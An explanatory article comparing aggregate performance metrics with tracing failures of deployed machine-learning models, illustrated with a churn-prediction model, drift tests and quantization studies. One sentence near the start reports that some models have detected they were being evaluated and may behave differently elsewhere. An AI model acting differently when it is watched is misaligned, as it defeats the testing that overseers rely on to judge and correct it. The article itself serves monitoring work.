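# Tracing failures of deployed machine-learning models to particular inputs and events, compared with tracking aggregate performance

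## What are the two ways of monitoring a deployed model?

A machine-learning model is a program that developers fit to past examples instead of writing it rule by rule. It turns each new input into an output, such as a customer's record into a risk score or a question into a paragraph of text. Deployment begins when an organisation starts using the model, even partly, on live cases, and monitoring is any measurement people make of it from then on. These definitions roughly follow *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The report also explains why testing before release is not enough. Test environments leave out much of what happens in real use, many AI systems give different outputs for the same input, and some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they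 may behave differently elsewhere.

People can monitor whether a deployed model still does its job in two ways. They can track a summary figure, such as the share of correct outputs each week, or they can look for the particular input or event that caused a failure.

### A model that predicts cancellations

Take a music-streaming service that wants to know which subscribers are about to leave. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, work with such a model, which they fitted to a public dataset. It scores each subscription seven days before expiry and predicts whether the customer will fail to renew within 30 days after expiry. Suppose that it scores 100,000 customers a week. (That number and the others attached to this example are illustrative.)

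The input is a row of features, which are recorded facts about a customer such as age, country, payment method and hours of recent listening. The output is a risk score, and the service might send a discount to everyone whose score is above some threshold. The label is the correct answer, which here is whether the customer left. The service can't be sure that a customer has left until 37 days after the score. The wait is longer in some other industries. For example, a lender may not learn of a default until months after granting the loan.

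Once the labels are in, an analyst can count the correct predictions. If 90,000 of the 100,000 were correct, accuracy for that week is 90%. Accuracy is an aggregate metric, one number that summarises performance over many inputs. A log is a running record of individual events, and a trace is the stored record of one request or run, with its inputs, intermediate steps, settings and outputs. *Monitoring*, a chapter in Google's handbook on keeping large services running, lists metrics, logs and traces as kinds of monitoring data.

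What a team stores limits what it can later find out. A team with a log of predictions and labels can compute the weekly accuracy, but if it keeps only the resulting figure, such as 90%, it cannot identify the 10,000 customers whom the model misjudged. *Towards Observability for Production Machine Learning Pipelines* (2021) gives this as a reason to go beyond predefined health metrics, so that practitioners can search past outputs for failures that are hard to find. One practitioner in *It Comes in Notebooks* (2026), a study of how prototypes become working systems, described keeping records of which inputs produced which predictions, which the team used to investigate odd outputs.

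### What counts as a failure

In ordinary software, a single output that contradicts the specification is a bug, but *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021) points out that learned models have no such specification. People expect a model to be wrong sometimes and judge it by whether it mostly fits the problem, usually by measuring its accuracy on examples they hope are representative. On this view, a streaming model that wrongly flags a contented customer has not malfunctioned, because 10,000 errors are expected each week.

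However, *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) warns that treating individual errors as inevitable displaces responsibility for the harm they do to people, and adds that what seems inevitable changes as technology improves. Little is at stake when a customer gets an unneeded discount, but an applicant whom a lending model wrongly turns down has a real grievance, even if the model's average performance is excellent.

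The word "failure" has to cover both single outputs and patterns of outputs that do not do what the system is supposed to do. Misjudging one customer is a failure, and so is a rise in errors from 10,000 to 14,000 a week, even if nobody can show that any particular error was avoidable.

Many failures of deployed models are also silent, meaning that no monitor in place detects them. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) describes how the servers can stay up and every response can have the right format while the predictions get worse. The paper distinguishes the model, a function learned from data, from the system around it: the pipelines that prepare the data, the serving software, the application that uses the outputs, and the people who run them. A fault can start in any of these places and surface in another. One practitioner told Leest,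 Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, that a filter in the team's data processing had thrown away a quarter of its data and that the team didn't notice for a few months.

### Results and causes

In *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025), from the same Amsterdam-based group, reviewed 94 studies of machine-learning monitoring that drew on information about the system around the model. They describe two approaches. In the one they call result-focused, practitioners track how well the model performs and whether it has the effect its owners wanted, using accuracy, gaps in performance between social groups, or business figures such as customer retention.

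The other family, cause-focused monitoring, looks for what led to a failure, either individual inputs or changes in the input data that people can attribute to specific events. The survey includes three activities in this family. Drift detection compares recent data with older data to find changes in the environment. Data validation checks for defects such as missing values and impossible ages. Out-of-distribution detection flags single inputs that are far from anything in the training data, such as a photograph of a type of object the model wasn't trained on.

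Engineers used a version of this division before they applied it to models. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* says any monitoring system should address what is broken (the symptom) and why (the cause). It also warns that one person's symptom is another person's cause, which applies to models too. Slow reads are a symptom to the engineer who runs the database and a cause to the engineer whose website depends on it. At the streaming service, an empty listening-hours column would be a cause for the team that owns the model and a symptom of an earlier problem for the team that owns the data.

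Google advises spending much more effort on catching symptoms than causes, because an alert about a possible cause may wake someone over a problem that hurts no user. This makes sense for a website, where an error page shows up at once. The advice is harder to follow when the symptom is a wrong prediction and the label arrives five weeks later. As Leest and colleagues note in their 2026 paper, practitioners then monitor the input data instead, even though changes in the inputs correlate only weakly with loss of performance.

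The survey divides monitoring by purpose, which does not correspond neatly to the difference between examining one case and examining many. A drift test helps in the search for causes, but it summarizes thousands of inputs as one number that measures how much they have changed. Tracing proper begins when someone investigates what happened, since the number cannot be used to identify a particular event.

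### How precisely a cause can be named

An investigator may trace a failure to a single input, a group of inputs, an event inside the system or a change in the outside world. The streaming service could encounter all four while also tracking its weekly figure.

| What the service observes | Question it bears on |
|---|---|
| Weekly accuracy falls from 90% to 86% | How well is the model doing, and has it got worse? |
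| A loyal customer receives a high risk score | Why did the model misjudge this person? |
| Accuracy is 60% among 2,000 customers who use prepaid cards | For whom does the model work badly? |
| A table join fails and sets some customers' listening hours to zero | What broke inside the system, and what needs repair? |
| A competitor cuts its price | What changed in the market, and does the model need retraining? |

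Suppose the loyal customer spent three weeks travelling and played no music. The trace would show a listening figure near zero, which could plausibly explain the model's output, but establishing that one feature caused one output requires more evidence.

The prepaid-card customers form a slice, a subset of inputs with a shared property. The model misjudges 800 of the 2,000, compared with the 200 it would misjudge if it did as well on them as on everyone else. The extra 600 errors lower the weekly accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points, so an analyst has to measure the slice separately to see the problem clearly. This measurement shows where the failures occur, but not why.

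Aggregate figures can still give a useful clue when they are broken down by group. In four of the seven focus groups that Leest and colleagues held with 37 practitioners, teams split their figures by customer segment or similar groupings. When one team's predictions shifted, it found that false alarms had risen in some groups and missed cases had risen in others. Because every group had changed, the team had an early hint of an internal fault, and the cause turned out to be an outage in an upstream system.

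The failed join is an event, a change that can be dated and may cause failures. A join matches rows from two tables by a shared identifier, here a customer number. If the format of that number changes in one table, some customers no longer match their own listening records, and the software fills the gap with zeros. The price cut is also an event, but no engineer at the streaming service can repair it.

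Google allows one incident to have several root causes, and defines a root cause as a defect whose repair gives confidence that the incident will not happen again in the same way. The new number format would be one root cause of the failed join, and the lack of any check for a sudden rise in customers with zero hours would be another.

### Changed inputs, concept drift and faulty records

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model meets now and the data of an earlier reference period. Write *X* for the inputs and *Y* for the labels. The probability of seeing a given customer with a given outcome splits into two factors:

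*P*(*X*, *Y*) = *P*(*X*) × *P*(*Y* | *X*)

The factor *P*(*X*) describes which inputs occur and how often. It changes when, for example, a promotion brings in many younger subscribers. This is feature drift, and it may do no harm if the model handles younger subscribers well. The factor *P*(*Y* | *X*) describes how the correct answer depends on the input. A change in it is concept drift. Perhaps 5 in 100 customers who listened for 20 hours a month would leave before the competitor's price cut and 12 in 100 after it, so the right prediction changes even though the customers' data look the same. According to the survey by Leest and colleagues, concept drift usually lowers performance and is hard to detect because it involves a quantity that nobody observes directly at the time. A real price cut would probably change both factors, since some customers would try the rival service and listen less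 before they cancelled.

A data-integrity fault is an error in how data are recorded or processed before they reach the model, while the world itself stays the same. In their 2026 paper, Leest and colleagues distinguish the actual value *X* from the recorded value *X*\*. For example, a customer who played 20 hours of music might be recorded as having played 0 after a failed join. The fault changes *P*(*X*\* | *X*), the probability of each recorded value given the actual value.

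On a dashboard, a failed join looks the same as a real decline in listening, because the average falls in both cases. When people actually listen less, more of them are likely to leave. A failed join doesn't change their risk of leaving, but it adds many active listeners who will renew to the group with zero recorded hours. This changes the link between *recorded* inputs and outcomes, which an analyst who trusts the records could mistake for concept drift. Such mistakes can badly distort estimates of the model's performance.

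Practitioners report that such faults are common. Data-integrity problems were the dominant kind of failure in six of the seven focus-group sessions. The sample is small and the researchers did not check the accounts against incident records, but participants came from banking, financial technology and e-commerce, so the pattern is probably not specific to one industry.

### From an alert to an event

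The survey illustrates cause-focused monitoring with an invented case. An online shop uses a model of cancellation risk to decide who gets a retention offer. One week the number of offers rises by 22%, and the marketing department cannot say why. Labels arrive a month late, so the team cannot yet measure the model's accuracy. The team finds that the model was retrained successfully four days earlier, so it is probably not stale. They also find that the average value of the user-activity feature has dropped.

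The team then looks for an explanation outside the company. The age mix of the users has not changed, and there was no public holiday. Activity has fallen equally in every segment, which a competitor's campaign that drew away young adults would not explain. Next the team follows the activity feature back through the data pipeline to a table of user sessions, and finds a notice about new recording software. The new version writes session length to a new field and leaves the old field blank in about 35% of events. The program that computes activity discards sessions with a blank length. The engineers rerun the calculation on data saved before the software change, and activity, risk scores and offers return to normal.

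The rerun provides decent evidence that the matching dates are more than a coincidence. The case is tidier than real ones because it was designed so that all the relevant records were available. In five of the seven focus-group sessions, practitioners had no systematic overview of how their data flowed from one step to the next. One participant recalled spending "a pretty busy two weeks" tracing a rise in false alarms to a changed setting in how source data came in. That participant's company kept a history of its settings but didn't automatically compare it with jumps in the monitored figures.

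Naveed and colleagues find the same imbalance in a separate collection of 94 academic and industry sources. Tools largely automate data collection and problem detection, while investigation still relies heavily on people. They also find little evidence of how well the tools work. Of the 78 sources that present a monitoring method or tool, 45 offer no formal evaluation, and only nine report an evaluation in live use.

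## What can an average performance figure show, and what does it hide?

The streaming service's weekly accuracy is an average over 100,000 customers, but it is also an average over slices. Divide the customers into groups that don't overlap, and write *w*ₖ for the share of customers in group *k* and *a*ₖ for the model's accuracy on that group. Overall accuracy is then

*A* = Σ *w*ₖ*a*ₖ

where the weights add up to 1. The same formula holds for any score that is a mean over inputs, such as the share of a chatbot's answers that reviewers judge correct.

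### Changes within and between slices

As with the prepaid-card customers, a slice affects the average only in proportion to its weight, so accuracy on a small slice can fall sharply with little effect on the average. If 1% of customers pay through an app store and the model's accuracy on them falls from 90% to 50%, *A* falls only to 89.6%, which a dashboard that rounds to whole percentages would still show as 90%. Even if the model misjudged all of them, *A* would be 89.1%.

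Larger changes in accuracy can cancel out in the average. Suppose a new version of the model is 5 points more accurate on the 40% of customers who are under 30, 10 points less accurate on the 20% who are over 60, and unchanged on the rest. The gain adds 0.4 × 5 = 2 points to *A* and the loss subtracts 0.2 × 10 = 2 points, so the average stays the same even though older customers now get noticeably worse predictions.

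*A* can also change while the model's accuracy on every group stays the same. Suppose the model is 94% accurate on long-standing customers and 78% on new ones, and new customers are a quarter of the total. Then *A* = 0.75 × 94 + 0.25 × 78 = 90%. If a promotion raises the share of new customers to a half, *A* drops to 86%. An engineer who saw only the two weekly figures might start looking for a fault in the model. If the model had also improved by one point on both groups, *A* would still have dropped, to 87%. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

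### Individual answers that change

Within a slice, too, gains on some inputs can cancel losses on others. This can happen with quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision so that it runs faster and more cheaply. Developers usually check a quantized model by comparing its accuracy with the original's. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) also counted flips, answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Across seven question-answering tasks, six quantization methods kept accuracy within about 2 percentage points of the original, while up to 13.6% of answers flipped.

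*The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) uses *p*₁₀ for the probability that the original model is right on an input and the quantized one wrong, and *p*₀₁ for the reverse. Inputs that both models get right count equally toward each model's accuracy, so the difference between their accuracies is *p*₁₀ − *p*₀₁. The accuracies are equal whenever these two probabilities match. Two models that are each 90% accurate could fail on the same inputs, or they could fail on entirely different ones and disagree on 20% of all inputs.

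The number of answers that flip from right to wrong often matches the number that flip from wrong to right, even though a model usually has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to fix, and a wrong answer to a four-option question can become right in only one way. Dutta and colleagues explain the balance by the margin, the gap in probability between the model's first and second choices. Quantization adds small errors, which can swap the two choices when the margin is thin, and margins tend to be thinner where the model is wrong. In one 4-bit version of the language model Llama 2 70B, 5.0% of the originally correct answers changed, compared with 13.2% of the incorrect ones. Somewhat more than a third of the changed wrong answers became correct.

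Image models behave similarly. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) tested models converted to 8-bit versions for use on devices. The conversions that preserved accuracy still changed 2.4 to 4.1% of decisions. Two builds of the same model that differed only in the 256 sample images used to set the conversion disagreed with each other about as often. Two of the conversion tools changed decisions on the same inputs 31.8 times more often than if their changes had been independent, so some inputs are fragile whichever tool a developer picks.

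Dutta and colleagues argue that flips matter even if the average holds, because a compressed model is supposed to stand in for the original. In their tests on open-ended dialogue, with GPT-4 as the judge, models with many flips did significantly worse than the originals. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, object that flips happen even when the model has not changed. When they ran the same small language model twice on 25,282 questions, 1.31% of its answers flipped, because tiny rounding differences build up during the calculation. When they moved it to other hardware or serving software, between 2.4% and 2.8% of its answers flipped.

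Two of their modified versions of this model illustrate the objection. One used 8-bit numbers throughout. It flipped 8.71% of answers, but it gained about 1,100 correct answers and lost about as many, so its accuracy moved by only 0.04 points. The other used 8-bit numbers only for part of the calculation that relates words to one another. It flipped 9.03% of answers, losing roughly 1,240 correct ones and gaining only 1,040, so its accuracy fell by 0.79 points. The two versions differ clearly in accuracy but barely in the number of flips.

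Accuracy is therefore the better measure of whether a change made the model worse overall, but the flip rate better shows how many people will see a different result. A different result matters to a customer who relied on an answer that the model used to get right.

### How many outputs a team must grade

Whether anyone notices a small fall depends on how many outputs they grade, either against labels or by having reviewers judge them. Suppose a team grades *n* outputs in each of two periods. If the true success rate is *p*, the measured rate varies by chance with variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, and the difference between two independent periods has twice that variance. To detect a fall of size δ, the team needs roughly

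*n* ≈ 2*p*(1 − *p*)(1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

graded outputs per period. The figure 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% when nothing has changed, and 0.84 gives the team an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of size δ.

Take a language-model service that normally succeeds on 90% of requests, and a fault that lowers success to 70% on the requests it affects. If the fault affects 0.8% of traffic, the average falls by 0.008 × 20 = 0.16 points. The formula then gives 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 7.84 / 0.0016², or about 550,000 graded requests per period. If the fault affects 16% of traffic, the average falls by 3.2 points and about 1,400 requests are enough. The affected share is 20 times larger and the sample 400 times smaller, because the fall enters the formula as a square. (The two shares of traffic come from a real incident at a language-model provider; the success rates are illustrative.)

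The collapse among app-store customers lowers the streaming service's overall figure by 0.4 points. Detecting a fall that small takes about 88,000 labels a week, and the service can just manage it because it eventually gets 100,000, one for every customer. A team that pays people to grade 1,000 chatbot answers a week could only expect to detect falls of about 3.8 points or more. The formula also accounts only for chance. If the mix of customers changes as well, a team with a large sample will detect a fall but won't be able to tell from it whether the model got worse.

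A team can try to catch smaller drops in performance by lowering the threshold for an alert, but it will get more false alarms. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes one monitor that raises an incident when more than 4% of calls fail within an hour. In the study's records from Microsoft, 11.0% of the generative-AI incidents raised by monitors were false alarms, compared with 3.8% for other cloud services.

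Measuring the affected requests separately takes far fewer graded requests. Their success rate falls from 90% to 70%, and grading about 60 of them per period is enough to detect a fall that large. They make up 0.8% of traffic, so about 7,500 requests would contain 60 of them. But the team must first identify which requests to measure, which is a separate problem.

Another way to save effort is to put the same questions to the model before and after a change. Most of the variation between two samples comes from some questions being harder than others, and using identical questions removes it. Kübler and colleagues show that, if the model is no worse, the variance of the difference is the flip rate divided by the number of questions. With accuracy near 50% and a flip rate of 10%, typical values in their experiments, this is a fifth of the variance for two independent samples, so a fifth as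 many questions are enough. They also suggest dropping questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong, since these add work without helping to detect a change.

Customers don't send the same requests every week, so a team can do this only with a fixed test set. It works well for checking a new version of a model, but it may miss a fault that affects only certain customers or only some of the servers that handle live traffic.

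### When a review finds no failures

Suppose a reviewer reads 300 of a chatbot's answers, looking for invented quotations, and finds none. The true rate need not be zero. If a fraction *q* of all answers contain an invented quotation, the chance of finding none in *n* independent answers is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *q* at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

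(1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *q*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *q*, ln(1 − *q*) is close to −*q*, so *q* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

For the 300 answers the bound is 1%. A chatbot that writes 100,000 answers a week could be inventing quotations in up to 1,000 of them, and the reviewer's clean result would still be unsurprising. Strict standards therefore require a lot of grading. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) proposes a ceiling of one failure per 1,000 requests, weighted by severity, for uses such as credit decisions and medical triage. Even without the weighting, a team would need to grade 3,000 randomly chosen outputs and find no failures to support a claim that its system meets this standard.

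The rule also assumes that the check can detect a failure. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal assistant built from language models, with 827 automated checks on its operation. For months, 67 of them passed every time because a mislabelled field had left them with no code to run. Passes from an empty check put no limit on the failure rate, however many there are. Wu discovered the problem after deliberately introducing a fault that a new check should have caught and seeing the check pass.

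### Silent and loud failures

Pandey and Singh (2026), in *Failure Atlas*, distinguish silent failures of language-model services from loud ones, which produce a signal that ordinary monitoring picks up, such as an error code, a crash or a timeout. In the two silent failures among their catalogue's five entries, the server returned HTTP 200, the standard success code, with the wrong content. They argue that records undercount silent failures because engineers investigate what sets off an alarm. That is plausible, but five entries are too few to show how large the undercount is.

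One team found a silent failure while stress-testing software that passes conversations from one model provider to another. With five conversations at a time, the software worked almost perfectly. With 100, the share of conversations that kept their context fell to about 28%, because simultaneous requests were overwriting a shared history and some replies drew on other people's conversations. Every request returned HTTP 200, the code for success, so the failure did not show up in the error rate. The team noticed it only because they were also scoring the conversations for continuity, which is an aggregate metric too.

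*Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026; a different Pandey) gives an example in which a second metric also exposes the problem. Over five weekly windows, accuracy stays between 0.86 and 0.88 while the outputs shrink from 20 categories to 3, which the paper gives as a 6.5-fold fall in diversity. These figures come from a simulation in which Pandey held accuracy steady by design, although Bajaj cites them as empirical data. The simulation shows that accuracy can hold steady while diversity falls, but this is clear anyway because accuracy scores each recommendation separately, so a system that keeps recommending similar items can score well every time. Pandey also reports that a real recommendation system became repetitive for one to two weeks before anyone noticed, but gives few figures for it. The remedy there was to measure diversity, which is another aggregate.

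In Wu's assistant, failures could reach the user as convincing text. One nightly job was meant to summarise themes from about 290 notes, but a malformed character caused an error, and error messages replaced the notes. The language model then wrote a confident analysis of a nonexistent crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the system delivered it as a routine digest. Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 silent incidents, which had lasted between 13 hours and 60 days. A person reading the assistant's output noticed about 70% of the silent failures. The system had 4,286 software tests, but Wu included only incidents that the automated checks had missed, so the study can't show how often such checks succeed.

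Bajaj collected 36 incidents from court documents, regulators' files, company reports and the press, and classed 19 of them (53%) as silent. The incidents are not a random sample. If they were, the 95% interval for the share of all failures that are silent would run from about 37% to 68%. Bajaj acknowledges that incidents that reach a court are severe by definition. Failures that nobody notices have longer to do serious harm, which probably raises the silent share in such a collection, but failures that are still undiscovered are missing from it, which lowers the share.

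The way incidents were classified casts further doubt on the 53% figure. Five of the 19 silent failures are failures of the evaluation process, which Bajaj's scheme treats as silent by definition. Without that group, the figure is 14 of 31, or 45%. The collection also includes the British Post Office's Horizon system, which was accounting software and not AI in the usual sense. Bajaj alone decided which incidents were silent. A second annotator agreed with Bajaj on all 20 incidents in a sample, but judged only the type of failure. The annotator was Pandey, whose simulation Bajaj cites, and Bajaj discloses this connection. The 53% is best read as evidence that many serious public failures escaped monitoring, not as an estimate of how often failures do so in general.

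Companies' internal records give lower figures. Chen and colleagues studied incidents in Microsoft's generative-AI services from 2020 to 2024. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) examines every high-severity incident over three months of 2025 in a Microsoft service that runs AI models.

| Source | Incidents counted | Share that monitors did not catch first |
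|---|---|---|
| Wu | 22 in one personal assistant, all chosen for being silent | 100% |
| Bajaj | 36 public incidents, mostly severe | 53% |
| Chen and colleagues | Generative-AI incidents at Microsoft | 38.3% |
| Ranganathan and colleagues | 156 high-severity incidents at Microsoft | 26% |

Much of the spread comes from what each author counted. Most of the 156 incidents involved server errors, which are easy to detect automatically. Chen and colleagues included cases where the service ran normally but its output was bad, and they note that users often had to report these. Their figure for other cloud services was 13.7%, so generative AI does seem harder to monitor. However, nearly half the generative-AI services were still in development or preview. None of the four figures includes failures that no monitor or person detected.

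### What only an average can show

Wu traced the invented crisis at Hugging Face to its cause and fixed it, essentially by redirecting the error messages. But this one striking failure doesn't show how often the assistant made things up. It could have come from a system that fabricates one digest in ten or one in ten million. To tell these apart, someone has to count the failures and divide by the number of outputs, as an aggregate metric does.

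Engineers also need a rate to judge whether a repair worked. Ranganathan and colleagues changed how their service handled long-running requests, which had been timing out. For one customer, the share of requests that timed out fell from 2.72% in February 2025 to 0.47% in March. A trace of one timed-out request could have suggested the repair, but it could not have shown that timeouts became less common. The comparison is only suggestive, because other things may have changed between the two months and the authors chose this customer to illustrate the trend.

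Choosing between two models also requires averages. Each will fail on some inputs that the other handles well, so a supporter of either could list mistakes made by the other. A fair comparison gives both models the same inputs and scores them by the same rule. The result still depends on the mix of inputs, as the weighted sum shows, but the mix is explicit, so people can debate whether it suits the intended use.

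Averages matter most when a loss is small and spread across all of a model's work. Suppose the streaming model's accuracy falls by 2 points in every slice. Weekly errors rise from 10,000 to 12,000, but the extra errors look like the usual ones. An investigator who picks an error at random has a five-in-six chance of picking one that would have been expected anyway. Comparing slices doesn't help either, because accuracy fell equally in all of them.

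Kübler and colleagues detected an even smaller loss of accuracy in a larger language model, a version of Llama 3.3 70B that used 8-bit numbers for part of its calculation. On 20,282 questions, it scored 0.29 percentage points below the original. By their main test, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 2.5% of the time if the two versions were equally good. The evidence is moderate, since one of their three tests did not reach the usual 5% threshold. About 850 answers changed between right and wrong, and roughly 60 more became wrong than became right. Examining any one of the new errors would not have revealed the decline, because some answers also become wrong when a model has not got worse overall.

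## What can be monitored when correct answers arrive late or never?

Kübler and colleagues could detect such a small loss because they knew the right answer to every question, which a team running a live model often doesn't. Teams learn about fraud, cancellations and loan defaults late. A bank may confirm fraud only after an investigation, a customer's report or a disputed charge, as Leest and colleagues note in their 2026 paper. Some labels never arrive. A lender can't observe whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid. If the streaming service sends a discount to a customer with a high risk score and the customer stays, it can't tell whether the offer worked or the prediction was wrong.

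The wait for correct answers varies between products. Shankar and colleagues interviewed 18 engineers for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022). One waited at least two weeks for feedback and called this delay the number one problem. Another, who had worked on recommender systems, knew almost immediately whether a user had clicked.

Some teams pay people to label recent inputs. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar and Garcia, 2024), a later version of the same study, describes a company whose freelancers labelled about 20 examples a day. By the sample-size formula above, 140 labels a week are enough to detect a fall of about 10 points from 90%, but not a much smaller one. Labelling also works only when the answer already exists, so people can label whether a document is an invoice but not which customers will cancel next month. Teams therefore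 fall back on methods that need only the model's inputs and outputs.

### Testing whether the data have changed

A two-sample test compares recent data with a reference sample, usually from a period when the model worked well. It measures how surprising the difference would be if both samples came from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a common choice, handles one feature at a time. Write *F*(*x*) for the share of customers who listen for at most *x* hours a month. The test uses the largest gap between the recent and reference shares:

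*D* = max |*F*ₙₒᵥ(*x*) − *F*ᵣₑ𝒻(*x*)|

If nothing has changed and each sample has *n* customers, *D* exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/*n*) only 5% of the time. A team that accepts a 5% false-alarm rate therefore sets its alarm at that value.

The alarm level is 0.136 for samples of 200 customers and 0.006 for samples of 100,000. Suppose the share who listen for at most 10 hours rises from 40% to 41% because the school holidays have ended. The test will usually miss this change with 200 customers and nearly always flag it with 100,000, though the change is equally unimportant in both cases. A significance test measures how confident one can be that a difference exists, and with 100,000 customers almost any real difference triggers an alarm. The survey by Leest and colleagues lists such over-alerting among practitioners' main complaints.

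Testing many features adds false alarms by chance. A team that tests 20 independent features each week at the 5% level will get at least one false alarm in 64% of weeks, since 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by 20 and tests each feature at the 0.25% level, which brings the weekly chance of a false alarm below 5%. It does little to prevent alarms about small but real changes, because with 100,000 customers it raises the alarm level for *D* only from 0.006 to 0.008.

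Some teams instead set a threshold on the size of the shift. The Population Stability Index, which is popular in credit scoring, sorts a feature's values into bins and computes

PSI = Σ (*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ) ln(*p*ₖ/*q*ₖ)

where *p*ₖ and *q*ₖ are the shares of recent and reference inputs in bin *k*. A common rule is to raise an alarm above 0.2. This index has trouble with small samples. With ten equally filled bins and a large reference sample, it averages about 9/*n* when nothing has changed, which for 50 recent inputs is 0.18.

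In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on census records with no drift. With 50 records a day, the index raised a false alarm on all 30 days. With 200, it raised one on an average of 1.6 days, and with 300 or more it raised none. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test averaged less than one false alarm in 30 days at every sample size. Singh concludes that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the detailed counts are identical with and without it, so this simulation doesn't support that claim.

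Teams can run the same tests on the model's outputs. One test on the risk score replaces 20 tests on features, and it is unaffected by changes in features that the model doesn't use. But scores can also change when the model is working correctly. For example, they should rise if more customers are about to leave.

Neither kind of test can detect pure concept drift. If a competitor's price cut makes customers more likely to leave while their data stay the same, the inputs still match the reference sample and the model gives the same scores as before.

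### Estimating accuracy from old labels

A drift test doesn't tell a team how much accuracy the model has lost. Importance weighting can estimate this by reusing labelled customers from the reference period, counting each one more or less heavily depending on how common such customers have become. The weight of a customer with features *x* is

*w*(*x*) = *P*ₙₒᵥ(*x*) / *P*ᵣₑ𝒻(*x*)

and the estimated accuracy is

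*Â* = Σ *w*(*x*ᵢ)*c*ᵢ / Σ *w*(*x*ᵢ)

where *c*ᵢ is 1 if the model was right about reference customer *i* and 0 if it was wrong.

The earlier promotion raised the share of new customers from a quarter to a half. Among 1,000 labelled customers from the reference period, the model was right about 705 of the 750 long-standing ones (94%) and 195 of the 250 new ones (78%). Each new customer gets a weight of 0.5/0.25 = 2, and each long-standing one gets 0.5/0.75 = 2/3. The weighted number of correct predictions is 705 × 2/3 + 195 × 2 = 860, and the weights add up to 1,000, so the team can estimate without any new labels that accuracy drops from 90% to 86%.

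With dozens of features, a team can't count the customers of every type, but it can train a second model to distinguish recent customers from reference customers. If the two samples are the same size and this model gives a customer probability *s* of being recent, that customer's weight is *s*/(1 − *s*).

Importance weighting assumes that *P*(*Y* | *X*) has not changed. If the price cut also lowers accuracy to 88% on long-standing customers and 68% on new ones, true accuracy is 78%, but the estimate remains 86%. The method also needs labelled examples of every type of customer. If new customers had made up only 1% of the reference sample, 10 people would carry half the total weight and the estimate would be very noisy.

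Leest and colleagues tried importance weighting on the streaming data. They simulated a change in behaviour by drawing inactive users more often, and the estimated F1 score, which balances missed cancellations against false alarms, was off by 0.01 on average. Their simulation did not change how activity relates to cancellation, so it satisfied the method's assumption by design. The error was much larger when a failed join had corrupted the records.

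### Estimating accuracy from the model's confidence

A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to the outcome it predicts. If the streaming model gives a customer a 5% chance of leaving, it predicts renewal with 95% confidence. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) describes three ways to turn confidence into an estimate of accuracy. Suppose accuracy was 90% and average confidence was 93% in the reference period, and average confidence is now 89%.

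| Method | Calculation | Estimate | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | Take the current average | 89% | The model's probabilities are right on average |
| Difference of confidence | Subtract the fall in confidence from the old accuracy: 90 − (93 − 89) | 86% | The model is as overconfident as before |
| Thresholded confidence | Find the level that 90% of reference predictions exceeded, and count how many exceed it now (say 85%) | 85% | The share above that level still matches accuracy |

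These methods are convenient because they need only the final model's outputs and no examples of shifted data (*Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift*, 2023). But confidence depends only on the input, so a price cut doesn't change it. If 12 in 100 customers of some type now leave instead of 5, the model still predicts renewal for them with 95% confidence but is right only 88% of the time.

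A better formula would not solve this problem. If the customers' data were identical in two weeks, one with the price cut and one without, any method that uses only inputs and outputs would give the same estimate for both, so at least one estimate would be wrong. To detect the difference, the team needs either some labels or outside information, such as news of the price cut.

When the inputs do change, a team can still try to separate harmful shifts from harmless ones. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, do this by measuring disagreement between slightly different versions of a model. They train a neural network whose last layer has a probability distribution over its outputs, and draw many alternative sets of predictions from it. On held-out reference data, they repeatedly record the highest rate at which any set disagrees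 with the main predictions. In deployment, they raise an alarm if the highest disagreement rate on the new data exceeds nearly all of the recorded ones.

They tested the method on a hospital model that predicted deaths within 14 days. The model was trained on data from before 2018, and its performance barely fell in later years. The method raised few alarms over that period, fewer than the drift tests they compared it with. On images of lymph-node tissue, it detected a harmful shift between hospitals 99% of the time from 50 images. It was less reliable on heart-disease records, where it detected the shift 69% of the time from 50 patients, with large differences between runs. A drift test based on a classifier detected it 98% of the time.

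### Sequential tests for harmful shifts

Repeating a test every week makes a false alarm more likely, as testing many features does. At the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm within a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. A sequential test limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long it runs.

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), by Podkopaev and Ramdas, proposes a test for harmful shifts. As labels arrive, the test updates a lower bound on the model's average error since deployment. With high probability, this bound is correct at all times. The test raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds an upper bound on the error in the reference period plus a tolerance the team chooses. A change in the inputs that leaves the error the same would therefore trigger the alarm only by chance.

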